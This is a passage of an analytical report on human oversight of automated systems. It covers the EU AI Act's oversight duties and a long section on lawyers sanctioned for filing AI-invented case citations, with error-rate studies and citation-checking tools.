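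Green proposed moving oversight from the individual to the institution. An agency would have to show in advance that an algorithm was appropriate for the task and give evidence that the people assigned to oversee it were able to. The public could then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) raised a different worry. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, a valve had stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it was shut. Much of the blame went to the operators, who had acted on what the panel showed them.

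The pharmacist could be in this position. If the assistant uses the patient's weight from last year and the screen doesn't show the date, she may approve the wrong dose while appearing to have checked it. Her name is on the approval, but the people who designed the screen and failed to connect the scales are harder to identify.

### How far the objections hold

Green's claim about human ability is too strong if it means that oversight never works. Rewards and feedback helped people in Shaw and Nave's experiments to reject faulty answers, and radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial did better with AI. Results depend heavily on the task and working conditions. But this evidence supports the policies Green criticised only if they secure the right conditions, and merely requiring a human in the loop doesn't secure them.

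The AI Act's written requirements go further than that. It requires overseers to have training, authority and support, and if courts adopt Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of "effective", appointing an overseer won't be enough. Article 27 resembles the first half of Green's remedy. It requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess how certain high-risk systems affect people's rights before first use, and to describe their arrangements for human oversight. But they don't have to show that their overseers catch errors, and the public has no vote on the result.

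A defender of oversight rules can also argue that without them, some agencies would use the same flawed program with nobody watching, and anyone it wronged would have no official to appeal to. This is a good reason to keep a human available for appeals, even where the program is more accurate than the official on average, because an applicant may have facts that are not in the file. It is a weaker reason to have someone approve hundreds of routine outputs a day, where the evidence for human review is worse.

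The AI Act also partly addresses Elish's concern. It places duties on the developer and the deployer, who can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A pharmacist employed by a hospital isn't a deployer, so Article 26 places no duty on her personally. Under other rules, she can still be sued for negligence or lose her licence, much as a court can punish a lawyer who files a brief with invented cases.

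Records may matter more to her than the statute does. If the logs show that she approved the wrong dose after 20 seconds, an expert could treat this as a sign of automation bias, and the hospital could treat it as her failure. But if the same logs show that she had to review 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, she had at most 72 seconds for each on average, even with no breaks or other work. Because the hospital was supposed to give her the support to do the job, it would then be much harder to blame her alone.

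### Evidence on compliance

Nobody can yet measure how well Articles 14 and 26 work, because they don't apply before December 2027. Most of what is known about preparations comes from practitioners. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that companies asked to document their human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person understands the system, has time to use it properly or has ever overruled it. One specialist quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying once a human is looking.

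Since 2023, a related New York City law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit and to notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other employers may have been complying with the law, and some may not have used such tools. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer that believes its recruiters make the real decisions can conclude that the law doesn't apply to its tool, and an outsider can't distinguish this from a violation. California's rules could have the same problem because they also depend on how much the human contributes.

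The GDPR has a longer record, and the SCHUFA case shows that a determined applicant can win, though it can take years. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, and the case then had to go back to the German court.

Inspectors could learn more from figures than from charts, especially figures on how many outputs each person reviews, how long a review takes, how often the reviewer disagrees with the AI and which of them turns out to be right. The logs that Article 26 requires organisations to keep for at least six months would supply some of these figures. They wouldn't show who was right, and six months may be too short to find out. An employer may take a year to discover a bad hire, and may never learn that the software wrongly rejected someone.

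## Lawyers and invented citations

The AI Act places the deployer's duties on the hospital, not on the pharmacist, but an older kind of rule makes lawyers personally responsible for the court filings they sign, whichever tool or colleague drafted them. Looking up a cited case takes a minute or two with the right database, and judges punish lawyers who don't do it. If a personal duty can make people verify AI output, it should work for lawyers.

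### The duty and the first cases

In American federal courts, a lawyer's signature certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind her arguments. The first famous failure to do so was in *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023. Two New York lawyers whose client was suing an airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly for standing by the cases instead of correcting the record. This account comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains.

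In July 2024 the American Bar Association, a national body for lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512, which applies existing professional duties to generative AI (GAI). According to the legal data company Vaquill, the opinion requires managers to set clear policies for their firms, but how much checking is needed "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". Individual lawyers still have to decide how much is enough.

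The English High Court's *Ayinde* judgment of June 2025 dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the cited cases did not exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that such conduct could amount to contempt of court. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent it, because guidance alone had not been enough.

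### Penalties since then

Courts have since imposed much larger penalties, though not consistently.

| Case | What the lawyer did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon, 2025–26 | Deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law that rested on them | $110,204 |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | Did not check an AI-drafted brief and was not open about it | $2,500 |
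| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | Filed a correction that did not disclose the use of AI | $2,500 for each lawyer and six months' suspension from practice before that court |
| Law Society Tribunal, Ontario, June 2026 | Used invented citations | C$31,150 in costs |

Vaquill describes the three American orders. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) cites an expert who called the Ontario figure a Canadian record. False citations can also harm clients. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

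Judges penalize lawyers partly for how they respond after someone finds the error. In both *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges wrote that an honest response might have earned a lighter sanction. Some corrections have made things worse. Masnick (2026) describes a corrected brief that contained more invented cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in place. A Delaware judge considered the case in November 2026.

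### How the checks failed

Often nobody checked at all. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) found that the lawyer had used AI to draft a substantial part of her brief, if not all of it, and had not verified the result. Other lawyers have told judges that they had too little time, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) note in *Who Checks the Citations?*

The lawyers in *Mata* produced more material when challenged, but it came from the same model, so it was no evidence that the cases existed.

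Other lawyers relied on a person. The solicitor in *Ayinde* trusted his client's research. In Kansas, a judge sanctioned several lawyers for signing briefs with fabricated authority (Bloomberg Law, *Patent Lawyers Sanctioned for AI-Made Errors in Overstock Suit*, 2026). In a Delaware case, a local lawyer said he had received a brief at the last minute. The judge found that he and two colleagues had all broken professional rules, but fined only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A brief signed by several lawyers may appear to have been checked several times when each lawyer has only trusted the others.

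Lawyers can also misunderstand what the software does. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who wrongly believed that her AI platform checked its own citations and was connected to Westlaw, a commercial database of case law. Non-existent authorities appeared across eight filings. A lawyer can also cite an invented case without ever opening a chatbot. A senior English prosecutor cited one that apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

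### What the count can and cannot show

Charlotin's database covers court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 1,455 entries in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). There were 4 entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Lawyers make up a smaller share of a separate British collection of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classes 64% of these as involving people without a lawyer, 18% as involving lawyers, and the rest as mixed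 or unclear.

These counts don't show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong. That would require

*error rate = filings with invented citations / filings drafted with AI*

Nobody knows either number. The database leaves out errors that no one noticed and errors that a judge handled without a written decision. The number of filings drafted with AI is even harder to estimate, because most lawyers have no reason to disclose that they used it.

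At the pace up to October, American entries involving lawyers would reach about 2.2 times the 2025 total by the end of 2026. If the database caught the same share of errors in both years, lawyers' error rate would have fallen by about a quarter if they filed three times as many AI-drafted documents as in 2025, but risen by nearly half if they filed 1.5 times as many. The larger number of entries for people without lawyers likewise doesn't show that they are more careless, because they may have filed more AI-drafted documents.

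The worldwide count has recently begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Some of it may disappear as he finds more decisions from recent months, but it is steady enough to take seriously.

### How often the tools are wrong

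Liu and colleagues tested eight versions of ChatGPT that had been the free default at different times between 2023 and 2025. They gave each version 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the results. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were invented or attached to the wrong case name. The rate was 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newest of these models is about a year old, so the results are compatible with Charlotin's view that tools improved during 2026.

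Even a low error rate matters in a long brief. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false citation among 20 would be

*1 − (1 − 0.0123)²⁰ ≈ 22%*

for the best model and about 74% for GPT-5.1. Errors probably cluster, which would make the true chances lower.

Products built for lawyers search a legal database before they answer. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues found that leading products still gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those products have changed since the tests. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that researchers publish few such evaluations and that each covers particular tools at one point in time. A firm choosing a product today may therefore have no current error rate for it.

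*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) gives more recent figures for eight research systems that work in a similar way, tested on European data protection law and a national civil code. In the system with the lowest rates, which used GPT-5, only 1.2% to 1.5% of claims lacked support. But answers contained many claims, so 8% of answers on the civil code and 20% on data protection had at least one unsupported claim. In the worst system, nearly half of the answers on data protection did. An unsupported claim may still be true, but a lawyer would have to look it up to find out.

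### A real case can still be the wrong one

Software can do most of the work of confirming that a case exists. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free lookup tool, and developers can use its service to compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. But the tool can't show whether a real case supports the argument, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it didn't support.

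Liu and colleagues measured how well AI can find each kind of error. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added some false case summaries that models had written, and gave GPT-5 access to legal databases and the web.

| Error | Share that GPT-5 found | What a person would need to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | A complete database |
| The citation belongs to a different case | 100% | A complete database |
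| The quotation is altered | 95% | The text of the decision |
| The case does not support the point | 83% | A careful reading of the decision |
| The page number is wrong | 53% | An edition with official page numbers |

GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only about 41% of the passages it flagged contained a real error, and the share would probably be lower in ordinary briefs, which contain fewer errors than the test did. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, was correct in 76% of its flags but found fewer of the errors (63%, compared with 84% for GPT-5).

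Models also tend to choose a case when none fits. Demir gave ten models passages from court opinions and asked which of several *holdings*, the legal points that courts had decided, belonged with a citation. When the correct answer was "none of these", the six ordinary language models still picked a holding 38% to 86% of the time. The most cautious system, a specialised model that gives a probability for each option, did so 30% of the time, but it also rejected the right holding in 26% of the cases that included it. The models tested were mostly small, cheap ones on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better.

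Even a cited case that supports the point may not help the client. Hicks cites research in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. To spot these mistakes, a lawyer has to know what the client wants and what has already happened in the client's case.

### What courts could check themselves

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues propose that courts run every filing through a citation checker on arrival. This screening would help people without lawyers most, since few of them can afford commercial databases. In Canada, it is already reasonable to expect them to look up a case, because the national database CanLII is free.

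However, automatic rejection would be a mistake because free American databases are incomplete. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that a search of the Free Law Project's database didn't find, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them. A court could instead send a warning and give the filer a day to supply a copy of the decision.

So far, rule-makers have mostly restated the individual's duty to check citations. UNC Law Library reports that Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. California's bar and Texas have proposed similar rules. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI use but decided against it.

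### Does punishment deter?

The publicity around *Mata* evidently didn't stop enough lawyers from making the same mistake, though Simon Willison (2025) recalled expecting it to "inoculate a lot of lawyers." By February 2026, after years of news stories and training courses, the Fifth Circuit saw no excuse for not knowing about the problem. Some judges have said that earlier, lighter sanctions failed to deter lawyers, and Liu and colleagues argue that punishment won't solve the problem.

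The growing count shows that sanctions haven't stopped the failures, but there might have been far more without them. AI use grew at the same time, and judges and opponents learned to look for invented cases. There is no comparable group of lawyers who faced no penalty, and the decline in 2026 could reflect better tools, greater caution or both.

People who represent themselves are a rough comparison group for lawyers, because judges can fine them but they have no licence to lose. Liu and colleagues report that self-represented people's share of the incidents has risen every year. The share would rise if professional discipline made lawyers more careful, but also if more people without lawyers began using AI. In the American entries, it stayed at about 60% between June and October 2026.

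The fines alone may be too small and uncertain to change much. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs 20 minutes to look up 20 citations, at a cost of $100. If the chance of an invented case is 22%, the expected fine is

*0.22 × chance of being caught and fined × $3,000*

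which exceeds $100 only if that chance is above about 15%. The risk of losing the case or her licence gives her a much better reason to check, but only if she thinks somebody will notice.

Automatically screening citations would make it much harder to get invented cases past a court, so it might deter careless filing more than larger fines would. It would help less with real cases that don't support the argument, because an opponent or judge usually has to read a case to discover this. A pharmacist, unlike a lawyer, has no opponent who gains by finding mistakes, so a similar penalty for approving a wrong dose would probably be applied to a smaller share of errors.
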